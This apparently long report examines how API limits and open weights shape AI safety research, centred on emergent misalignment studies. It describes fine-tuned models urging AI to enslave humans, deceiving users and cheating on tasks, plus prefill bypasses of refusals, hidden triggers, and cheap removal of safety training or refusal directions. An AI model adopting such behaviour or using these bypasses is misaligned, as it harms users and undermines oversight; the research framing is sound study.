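Researchers use a low temperature to remove random variation that would hide the effect they are studying. Costa and Vicente studied how training a model to write insecure code affects its ability to play characters (*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). They had each model answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 characters, ten times, at a temperature of 0.1. When the original GPT-4o answered the same question repeatedly as the same character, its answers never differed by four or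 more points on the six-point scale. After training on insecure code, they differed by that much for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after training on secure code. At a temperature of 1, the original model's answers would probably have varied more too, and the team would have needed more answers to see the difference.

Sampling at a high temperature can help researchers find rare behaviour. With two possible tokens, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds, so an opening word that the model would use once in a million tries appears about once in a thousand. The method is limited because thousands of other unlikely tokens also become more common, and the text soon stops making sense. The samples show what the model could write, but they don't show how often it would do so for a customer.

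Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker with unrestricted access to sampling controls such as temperature and top-k might be able to work out logits from a series of queries, although they did not test this.

Costa and Vicente could still set the temperature for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in 2026. Anthropic removed the option that spring. According to its *Claude Platform* release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the user changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells customers to leave out all three for its newest models too. The release notes don't include a reason. Anthropic may want to protect the logits, or it may have found that its models work best at one setting.

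Researchers can partly make up for a fixed temperature by collecting more answers. If random variation doubles the standard deviation of a score, they need four times as many answers for the same precision, and the added burden is mainly financial.

### Prefill

Prefill works because a language model computes each token from all the text so far, including any part of the answer that the user wrote.

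Prefill lets a researcher write the start of a model's answer and so test whether a refusal depends on its opening words. Some models may refuse a dangerous request only because their training taught them to begin with an apology. If the researcher supplies the opening of a helpful answer instead, such a model will comply, while a more robust one will stop and refuse partway through. A researcher can also start an answer with a false claim to see whether the model corrects it. Attackers use the first method too, to get around refusals that depend on the opening words. Competitors gain very little from prefill because it returns only ordinary text.

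Anthropic stopped accepting prefill with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Fable 5.2 returns an error if a user tries it. Anthropic recommends written instructions instead. These are a reasonable substitute for controlling the format of an answer, but not for testing refusals, because a model can refuse an instruction to begin its answer with certain words. The last Opus model before the change, Opus 4.5, retires in January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

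Anthropic's documentation confirms that prefill has been removed. The claim that this has harmed safety research is an inference from what prefill does, although a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* listed it among the things needed for studying a model. As a partial workaround, researchers can presumably write a model's earlier turns by hand, since a conversation may include turns written by another company's model, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* documentation. Moore and colleagues' study of delusions used a similar design. Researchers can use this method to test how a model responds to earlier bad answers, but not whether it would abandon a bad answer halfway through.

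### Raw reasoning

Raw reasoning often shows why a model gave an answer, which the answer alone may not.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and other researchers at OpenAI (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. Before this training, its reasoning often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes mentioned a different character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Mentions of other characters appeared on many more prompts in models rewarded for incorrect advice than in models rewarded for correct advice. A user who saw only the answers could have noticed the bad advice but not the character behind it.

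Outsiders can't repeat this kind of study on Anthropic's current models. Anthropic's *Thinking* guide explains that customers never receive the raw reasoning. They can ask for a summary written by a different model, but newer models return nothing readable by default. Either way, customers pay for every token of the raw reasoning. The API also returns an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's software sends back with the next message so the model can continue from it.

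Anthropic used to be more open about its models' reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an essay written when o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model, called Anthropic's policy the most transparent because it showed users the full reasoning, while OpenAI provided only a summary. DeepSeek showed everything its R1 model wrote, and users liked this so much that Western companies came under pressure to do the same.

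Three other changes affect anyone who studies how Claude reasons. First, users can't turn reasoning off on Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*) or on any Fable model, though some smaller models still allow it. Kaplan's small, deliberately flawed model misbehaved much more clearly with reasoning off, but researchers can't run the same comparison on Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 sometimes skips reasoning on simple requests, and the response shows when it has, so outside researchers can compare answers with and without reasoning. This is weaker than asking the same questions both ways, as Kaplan could, because the model is more likely to skip reasoning on easy questions. Any difference in the answers might therefore come from the questions.

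Several Claude models may refuse requests to set out their internal reasoning in the answer. Anthropic labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". They could easily interfere with safety research, though the documentation doesn't say that they have. Someone studying whether a model explains its decisions honestly has to ask it to explain them. If the model refuses 100 of 1,000 such requests, the 900 it answers may not be typical, and the researcher can't tell how it would have answered the other 100.

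The third change limits where the encrypted copies work. In 2026 it became clear that users could sometimes recover encrypted reasoning, and Anthropic introduced rules to prevent it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a support article with the same title as the technical guide, describes the rules. Each encrypted block now works only with the instructions, tools and messages that originally came before it. If the user has changed any of them, the API returns an error or, if the user prefers, discards the block and lets the model answer without it. On several models, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked one. In any other account, the API discards the block without returning an error.

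The rules on editing first applied to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, and they cover every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic gives distillation as the reason. It says some companies use thousands of fake accounts to extract Claude's reasoning and train their own models on it, and that these models can gain dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic acknowledges that people also edit earlier messages for legitimate purposes, such as shortening a long conversation. It does not mention safety experiments, but the new rules make at least one kind harder. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files, and a researcher suspects that one sentence in the instructions caused it. The natural test is to remove that sentence, keep everything else, including the model's earlier reasoning, and see whether the model still deletes the files. Under the new rules, the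 researcher has to discard the reasoning or let the model reason afresh, so the test changes the reasoning as well as the instructions.

The account rule could also make it harder to replicate another team's work. If researchers replay a published conversation from their own account, the model answers without its original reasoning, and that alone may change the result. The API can list the discarded blocks, but only if the user turns on a setting.

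Public complaints from people who audit models are scarce. *did i catch claude cheating*, by a developer building a tool in which one model checks another, reports long passages of reasoning from Google's Gemini but little more than a preamble from Claude. This is one person's experience and doesn't show that Claude was hiding anything, but it suggests that an auditor can receive something labelled as reasoning and still learn very little from it.

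### The dispute over hidden reasoning

The two arguments for hiding raw reasoning are preventing distillation and safety, and AI companies made the safety argument early. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, OpenAI had both motives when it hid the reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024.

The safety argument against publishing models' reasoning is that doing so would make it less reliable as evidence of how they behave. Models sometimes write disturbing or embarrassing things in their reasoning, and if the public could read them, developers would want to train the models not to write them. But that training may teach a model to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning without changing what it does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes this case. The Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI,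 advises developers not to train reasoning to "look nice". It declines to recommend publishing the reasoning, so that developers don't face pressure to "sanitize" it.

One argument for showing raw reasoning is that summaries of it are hard to trust. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that nobody outside the company can compare a summary with the original. If a model writes thousands of words of reasoning and mentions once that it is probably being tested, a summary could easily omit the remark, which may be what a safety researcher most needs to see. The essay also argues that researchers need raw reasoning to test how well it predicts behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that reasoning does not perfectly reflect a model's internal computations. If the industry wants to rely on reasoning as a safeguard, outsiders have good reason to test how far it can be trusted.

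The Forum has a fairly good argument against showing raw reasoning to everybody. Public embarrassment does influence companies, and reasoning that a developer has trained to look harmless is misleading evidence. But secrecy did not prevent the grading pressure on reasoning that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Hiding reasoning removes one motive for interfering with it and also makes interference harder to detect.

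The argument is much weaker against showing reasoning to selected researchers under a confidentiality agreement. They could study the text without publishing the embarrassing parts, although their published findings might still put some pressure on developers. The distillation argument is also weaker, because a named researcher who has signed an agreement is much easier to hold responsible than the owner of a fake account. METR has already tested one of Anthropic's models through an API that showed its reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes a graduated system in which researchers, regulators and companies with critical applications would see more than ordinary users.

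Under such a system, somebody has to choose the researchers, and other scientists can't check a finding if the transcripts behind it are confidential. These problems are good reasons to make access broad and the selection independent, but not to deny access to all outsiders. Anthropic could build on its External Researcher Access Program, which already accepts requests to keep using some retired models, such as Claude Opus 3. The program could also offer researchers raw reasoning, prefill and the option to turn reasoning off.

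### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning through an API lets users change a model without receiving its weights. They upload example requests with the answers they want. The developer's servers adjust a copy of the model to make those answers more likely, and users can then query the copy. Businesses use this to teach a model their house style, and safety researchers use it to find out what else changes when a model learns something new.

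In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o this way for a paper called *Emergent Misalignment*. They used 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. None of the answers warned the user, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. When the team then asked about other subjects, including what the model would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, a reposted news report, puts the rate of troubling behaviour at about 20% on questions unrelated to code. The team chose questions that might provoke such answers, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

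*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the experiment's two controls. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Training on insecure code in an educational setting did not produce it either, even though the model was still learning to write insecure code. This suggests that the context mattered, perhaps because the original version was the only one in which the model gave users flawed code they had not asked for.

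Later evidence made the second control less reassuring. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples and found almost no misbehaviour on the original questions. Wrapping the questions in text that resembled the training requests made the model misbehave on some of them. GPT-4o showed no comparable increase. In GPT-4.1, at least, the educational setting had partly hidden the problem behind a trigger, and the researchers knew what text to try because they had chosen the training data.

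Anyone with an account could check the original finding and argue about it. In *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, another team fine-tuned GPT-4o with OpenAI's default settings and asked the question about ruling the world. The model replied that it would make kindness mandatory, which is odd but not sinister. The team concluded that the training had removed the model's filter without making it malicious.

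Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment in 2026 with 30 answers to each of eight questions. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers. Insecure code lowered GPT-4o's score from 93 to 68 and GPT-4.1's from 93 to 42, while secure code lowered neither. These results confirm that the behaviour gets much worse, but they don't show whether "unfiltered" or "misaligned" describes it better, since either would lower the score.

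OpenAI's own researchers could go further because they could examine the model's activations. Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect and showed that other kinds of bad training data also caused it. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The team compared the model's activations before and after training and found a pattern they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions. Training on 200 good examples was enough to reverse the damage from insecure code.

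Outsiders could not have done the work on activations through the API, but they discovered the effect that prompted it, and that work taught OpenAI how to detect and repair a flaw in its own model. Competitors gained little from the fine-tuning service because OpenAI kept the weights. The greater danger is misuse. Costa and Vicente cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset, or sometimes a harmless one, can weaken a model's safety training. A company that sells fine-tuning therefore has to monitor both what customers upload and how the resulting models behave.

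OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three stages, which it announced on 7 May 2026 and lists on its *Deprecations* page. From that day, organisations that had never used fine-tuning could not start. On 2 July, OpenAI shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new self-serve job. OpenAI gives no reason in the notice. A customer who posted the company's email in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money.

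The loss to research is easier to establish here than with prefill or sampling controls, because the emergent misalignment experiment requires fine-tuning. A university group that has never used OpenAI's fine-tuning service already can't repeat the experiment on the company's models. OpenAI could still arrange access privately, since the notice covers only self-serve jobs, but researchers would need the company's permission for each study. They can run similar experiments on open models, as many have, but they can't learn from those whether OpenAI's newest models share the flaw.

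Researchers can keep using the models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying models. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI will retire both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

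## Open weights

Researchers who download a model's weights don't need its developer's permission to study it. They can fine-tune it, read its raw reasoning, write the start of its answers and see every token probability, even if the developer stopped selling it years ago. They can also examine its internal computations as it runs, which ordinary APIs don't allow.

### Working inside a model

Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 48 layers. As the model processes a text, each layer updates a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone with the weights can record the activations, or change them partway through and let the computation continue.

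One common method looks for a direction, a pattern in these numbers that goes with some behaviour. The researcher averages the activations over bad answers and over good ones, and subtracts. Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per token, with an average of (4, 1) for bad answers and (1, 1) for good ones. The difference is (3, 0), so the direction is the first number. To remove it from an activation such as (5, 2), the researcher sets the first number to zero and gets (0, 2). In general, if v is the direction scaled to length 1 and h is the activation, then

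h_removed = h − (h · v) v and h_steered = h + c v,

where c is how strongly the researcher pushes the model along the direction, which is called steering.

Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence about what information it uses than reading them with a probe. If removing the direction that represents a user's politics stops the model from tailoring its answers, the model was probably using that information.

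To find a direction this way, researchers have to know which behaviour they are looking for. When they don't, they can use a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model that learns a long list of directions and describes each activation as a sum of just a few of them. Researchers then read the texts in which a direction is most active and guess what it stands for. The guesses can be wrong, but they suggest causes that nobody had thought to test.

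Researchers with the weights can also build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. They often do this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while leaving the original weights unchanged. Switching off the adapter restores the original model, so the two versions are easy to compare.

Downloaded weights don't change. A researcher who doubts a result on Qwen2.5-14B can rerun it on the identical model in 2035, whereas Facchini lost access to most of the commercial models within a year.

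### The search for the cause of emergent misalignment

Users of OpenAI's API found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects, but they could not see what had changed inside the model. In mid-2025, to find the cause, outside researchers studied open models and OpenAI studied its own models.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI summarise the outside work. Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion weights. In a model with 14 billion, up to 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% made sense. Anna Soligo and colleagues then subtracted average activations, as in the toy example, and found a single direction that made a normal model misaligned when added. Removing it reduced misalignment in many different misaligned models, including ones trained on other data.

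OpenAI's team found its "toxic persona" pattern with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million directions, which it had trained on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. The team selected 1,000 directions that had become more active after training on bad advice, steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour best. The toxic persona was the strongest of the ten, and several others were related to sarcasm. In ordinary text, the toxic persona is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters.

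The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training. If fine-tuning then rewards bad advice about cars, the easiest change is for the model to imitate a character who would give such advice, and that character behaves badly on other subjects too.

The toxic persona pattern also gave an earlier warning than behavioural tests. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score did not rise until the share of bad examples reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero, but the pattern was more active in the cheating version of GPT-4o. Other tests showed that this version deceived users more. However, Wang and colleagues knew which flaw they were looking for, and they acknowledge that an unknown one would be harder to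 find.

Outsiders needed only API access to discover the effect. With open weights, they found a direction that controlled it, in models small enough for many other groups to run. OpenAI could show that something similar happened in a commercial model, and could test versions of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Those versions became about as misaligned as the safety-trained ones, so the effect could not simply be a loss of safety training.

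### Later work on the same open models

If OpenAI's explanation is right, the bad character should exist before anyone fine-tunes the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on Qwen2.5-14B without the backing of a company or university. Nadaf had the unmodified model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Answers on four unrelated subjects produced much the same small group of activation directions.

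Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout training on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equally large random group changed nothing. When Nadaf added the directions to the unmodified model, as many as 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. These results are good evidence for OpenAI's explanation, at least in this model. Removing the directions is less useful as a remedy, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. A developer trying to teach the model something legitimate might have the same problem.

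Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the direction. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Each layer of this model has 16 attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one head at a time from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations in the misaligned direction. Of the 368 heads they tried, three were among the five with the largest effect in all three models.

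They then did the reverse, replacing the output of the top five heads in each misaligned model with that of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. The medical model improved less, from 38.9% to 22.9%, which means that much of its misalignment must come from other parts of the model. Replacing random heads had little effect. The final test used only nine questions, so the exact percentages could easily change.

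Open weights also let outsiders correct one another. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the fast recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The team also found that an abrupt change in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, didn't reliably track the model's behaviour.

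OpenAI had reported a similarly quick recovery in GPT-4o, after 200 good examples. That result may well be sound, since the team used different data. But outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's internals to see what the recovery changed.

### How far open models trail

These findings matter most if they also hold for the models companies now sell. By most measures, the best open models trail these by only a few months. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap at four months for the first part of 2026.

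Mozilla got a similar figure, 4.4 months, from the length of the software tasks that models can complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model should therefore manage tasks about

2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one.

The gap is wider on some tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the gap had not narrowed further. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, or test questions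 may have ended up in their training data. None of these estimates include closed models that companies haven't released.

The three-month gap applies to the models researchers could download, but safety researchers often study models that are much further behind. Nadaf, Rao and colleagues, and Haseeb and Tahir all published in the second half of 2026 using versions of Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024, so the gap for the models they studied was closer to two years. One reason is that smaller models need less hardware. A model with 14 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 28 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte chip. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and needs 25 of those chips, and fine-tuning it takes far more. Using the same old model also makes results easier to compare with earlier ones.

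### Whether findings carry over

The central finding about emergent misalignment held in both small open models and GPT-4o. Outside researchers and OpenAI used different methods on very different models, and both found internal directions that could switch the behaviour on and off. Their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

One well-known result did not carry over. GPT-4o had stayed well behaved when the insecure code was for a security class, but Nadaf got a different result on Qwen2.5-14B. Models trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the classroom version 4.5% to 8.0%. Someone who had tested only this model's answers would have concluded that the classroom setting offered no protection. (The very first training step did push the model slightly harder towards misalignment with the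 plain version, so the difference was there internally but never showed up in what the model wrote.)

Open models also differ widely from one another. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gave eight of them the same kinds of harmful training, and their susceptibility ranged across almost all of the paper's scale. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but newer models were not consistently safer. Some of the others became less capable or less coherent, which can lower a safety score even when the model's inclinations haven't changed.

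A result from one open model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about other models. It becomes more convincing if it holds across several model families and doesn't weaken as the models get larger. The next step is to test it on a commercial model. For emergent misalignment, that means fine-tuning one, which is becoming harder as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service. Checking a commercial model for the internal direction would require the developer's cooperation.

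### Dependence on a few model families

If findings vary so much between models, researchers' choice of model matters. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified about 157,000 scientific papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used language models. Of the 2026 papers that used several model families, 87.2% included an open one. Qwen appeared in 62.1%, almost as many as OpenAI's GPT models. Meta's Llama fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in 2026. These figures cover every field, so safety research could look different.

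In papers that relied on a single model family, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, but much of this came from researchers in China. Among single-family papers with no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9.2% used a Chinese open model and 18.5% another open model. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that the magazine WIRED counted more than 60 papers by US authors that used Qwen, a Chinese model family, at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

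Researchers could therefore mistake a quirk of Qwen for a general fact about language models, especially in the follow-ups on emergent misalignment. They also depend on a few companies continuing to release weights. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Meta's Muse Spark as available through an API, although both companies built their reputations among researchers on open models. Nobody can take back the copies of Qwen2.5 that researchers already have, but those copies will increasingly differ from the models in use.

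### Removable safeguards

The methods that researchers use on open models also work for people who want to misuse them. Toh and Jain (2026) collect the evidence in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. One team removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another did the same to similar models by training them on around 100 examples. Refusals can also be disabled without further training. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activations that controls whether a model refuses, and removing it prevents most refusals.

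Some open models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's CAISI was milder in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), where it called the model's safeguards and security mixed. CAISI also judged the model's hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

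Z.ai itself helped write one of the fuller accounts of these risks, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a developer can open a closed model later but can't undo an open release. After release, the developer can't see who is using the model or for what, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. They add that running and retraining the largest models takes money and skill, which keeps out many would-be attackers. But one capable group can strip the safeguards and share the result with everyone else, which weakens that protection.

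A developer should try hard to remove an open model's safeguards and then test it, since somebody else will try to remove them too. The developer also has reason to sell the model through an API for, say, six months before releasing the weights, because it can see how people misuse the model and still decide against release. The delay would leave outside researchers studying an older model.

### Filtering the training data

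Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the training data before pre-training, because a model can't easily reveal what it never learned. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering text related to biological weapons out of the data for some of them. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on such text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after pre-training had withstood. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects from the filtering.

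In work on personas, Nadaf similarly found that keeping the bad directions out during training prevented misalignment, while three attempts to edit them out of the finished weights failed.

Filtering training data is only a partial safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, as a search tool would. A determined attacker could also train for longer, since 300 million tokens is a tiny fraction of the 6 trillion in Olmo 3's training mix, though finding enough relevant text might be hard. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good assistant, but much of what makes a model good at breaking into software also makes it good at writing and repairing it.

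### Arguments over opening the strongest models

The best argument for open release in safety research is that researchers don't need anyone's approval to do the work. Rao and colleagues could publish an unwelcome correction without asking Alibaba, and Haseeb and Tahir could work from a university in Lahore. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can run open models on their own machines, which matters to an organisation that can't send its security data to an outside company. Mozilla's examples are less closely related to safety but hard to dismiss. In one, a broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them.

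Biology offers causal evidence that opening a research tool broadens the research done with it. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper and easier for academics to use. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) compared how research using those mice changed after the agreements with how research using other engineered mice changed, so that a general boom in mouse research would cancel out. Follow-on research rose significantly, mainly because scientists explored more varied questions. The published version reports that new researchers entered the field and that scientists did not create fewer new mice. Open weights also make a research tool easier to access, so a similar effect on AI research is plausible. But the study does not show whether the benefit outweighs the danger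 of misuse, which is much greater for a powerful AI model than for a laboratory mouse.

Defenders also argue that one more release adds little risk when a similar model is already available. This is often true of a single release. Critics can reply that every developer can point to the previous release to justify its own, so the abilities available to criminals keep rising without anyone having decided that they should. With a gap of three to seven months between closed and open models, society has about that long to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model.

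Toh and Jain would keep small models open and give vetted organisations controlled access to the strongest ones. The work on emergent misalignment partly supports them, because researchers learned a great deal from models with 3 to 14 billion weights. It also shows the weakness of relying on small models, since the results from Qwen2.5-14B on the classroom code were misleading. Independent researchers need to repeat such experiments on the strongest models. They could do this on the developer's own servers, with no public release, if the developer let them read and change activations and publish their findings. Until developers routinely offer this access, large open models are the closest substitute that outsiders can use without permission.

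## Training data, checkpoints and training methods

Researchers who have only a model's weights can work out what it computes, but they usually have to guess why it learned to do that. For example, if OpenAI's explanation of emergent misalignment is right, Qwen2.5-14B learned its bad character from its pre-training text. Alibaba has not published that text, so outsiders can't trace the character to particular documents.

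How to correct a harmful behaviour depends on its cause. Suppose a model tells an engineer to switch off a safety valve. Its developer may have trained it on examples that give this advice, which then need to be removed. The model may instead be repeating one forum post word for word, or it may have learned from thousands of harmless examples to offer the quickest fix and applied that habit to valves. A researcher with the training data can search it for the advice, but one with only the weights will struggle to tell these cases apart. Researchers with checkpoints can also see when the behaviour appeared. If the model first gives the advice after its reward training, that is probably the stage to examine.

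### Fully open releases

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia in 2023 for this kind of study. Its models have from 70 million to 12 billion weights, and all learned from the same public text in the same order. In *Introducing Olmicro*, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) calls Pythia one of the most widely used suites of its kind, but points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

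Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026, and it is meant as a modern replacement. The smallest of its five models takes about a day to pre-train on one eight-chip machine, so a university group could repeat the whole run with a change in the data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe two other 2026 releases that are almost as complete.

| Release | Size (weights) | Training data | Checkpoints | Other material |
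|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | Full text and its order | 154 per model | Training code |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Text for every stage, and the larger pools it came from | All intermediate ones | Code for training, data processing and testing; logs |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | All datasets used | One per post-training stage | Training and test code |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion | Data mixtures | Every major stage | Settings, training code, test procedures |
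| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | All training data | 1,707 in total | Code, test results |

All of these models are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Ai2 could use its four smaller Olmicro models to predict the largest one's average score on ordinary ability tests to within 0.3 points, which is encouraging for small experiments. But a safety problem may not grow as smoothly with model size.

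### Findings that needed the data or the checkpoints

Stella Biderman and colleagues, who made Pythia, used their own release to study gender bias. Starting from late checkpoints, they reran roughly the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns in the text changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less stereotyping on bias tests. Since the rest of the training was the same, the change in pronouns must have caused the difference. They could have measured the bias with only the finished weights, but they could not have traced it to the text in this way.

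Experiments with checkpoints have also shown that models with the same low test score can differ in how close they are to acquiring a skill. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, took two checkpoints of Olmo 2 that each solved 3.5% of a set of artificial arithmetic problems. They then trained both in the same way, rewarding correct answers. In its best run one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the other 55%. If the skill had been dangerous, a tester who looked only at the initial scores would have rated the two models equally safe.

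Researchers can use the training text itself to show that a score is inflated. Olmo 3's instruction-following model scored 18% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, after training to imitate example answers, 28.4% after training on pairs of answers, and 32.9% after reward training. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that the reward training data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles, and that the data for the previous step contained none. The last 4.5 points therefore probably came from training on the test, and the earlier 10.4 from a real improvement. ZebraLogic measures reasoning, but leaked questions can inflate a safety score in the same way, as in the hypothetical case of Larch.

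Researchers also use open data to check their tools. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) uses two Olmo models to test a method for detecting memorised questions. The models' developers say the training data included those questions. The method flagged both models, though some measures gave weaker evidence for the older one. Researchers need known cases like these to judge how far to trust such a method on a model whose training data is secret.

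Much of this work is about ability and measurement, and safety studies that rely on open data are still fairly rare. *Deep Ignorance* is an important exception, because O'Brien and colleagues had to control the whole training set to show the effect of removing text about biological weapons. Studies of when skills emerge may also help safety research. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares checkpoints from nine open models, and researchers could do the same to study when deception or flattery emerges.

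### Random rewards and Qwen2.5-Math

In 2025 a surprising result showed how much can go wrong when researchers study weights without the data behind them. It concerned reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the common version of this training, called GRPO, the software samples several answers to a problem and gives each a reward r, normally 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

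A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r).

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards decided by coin toss. The model's score on MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Coin-toss rewards should teach a model nothing useful on average, because right and wrong answers both have an expected advantage of zero. Rewards that favoured wrong answers could also raise the score. The same methods often did nothing for Llama 3 or Olmo 2.

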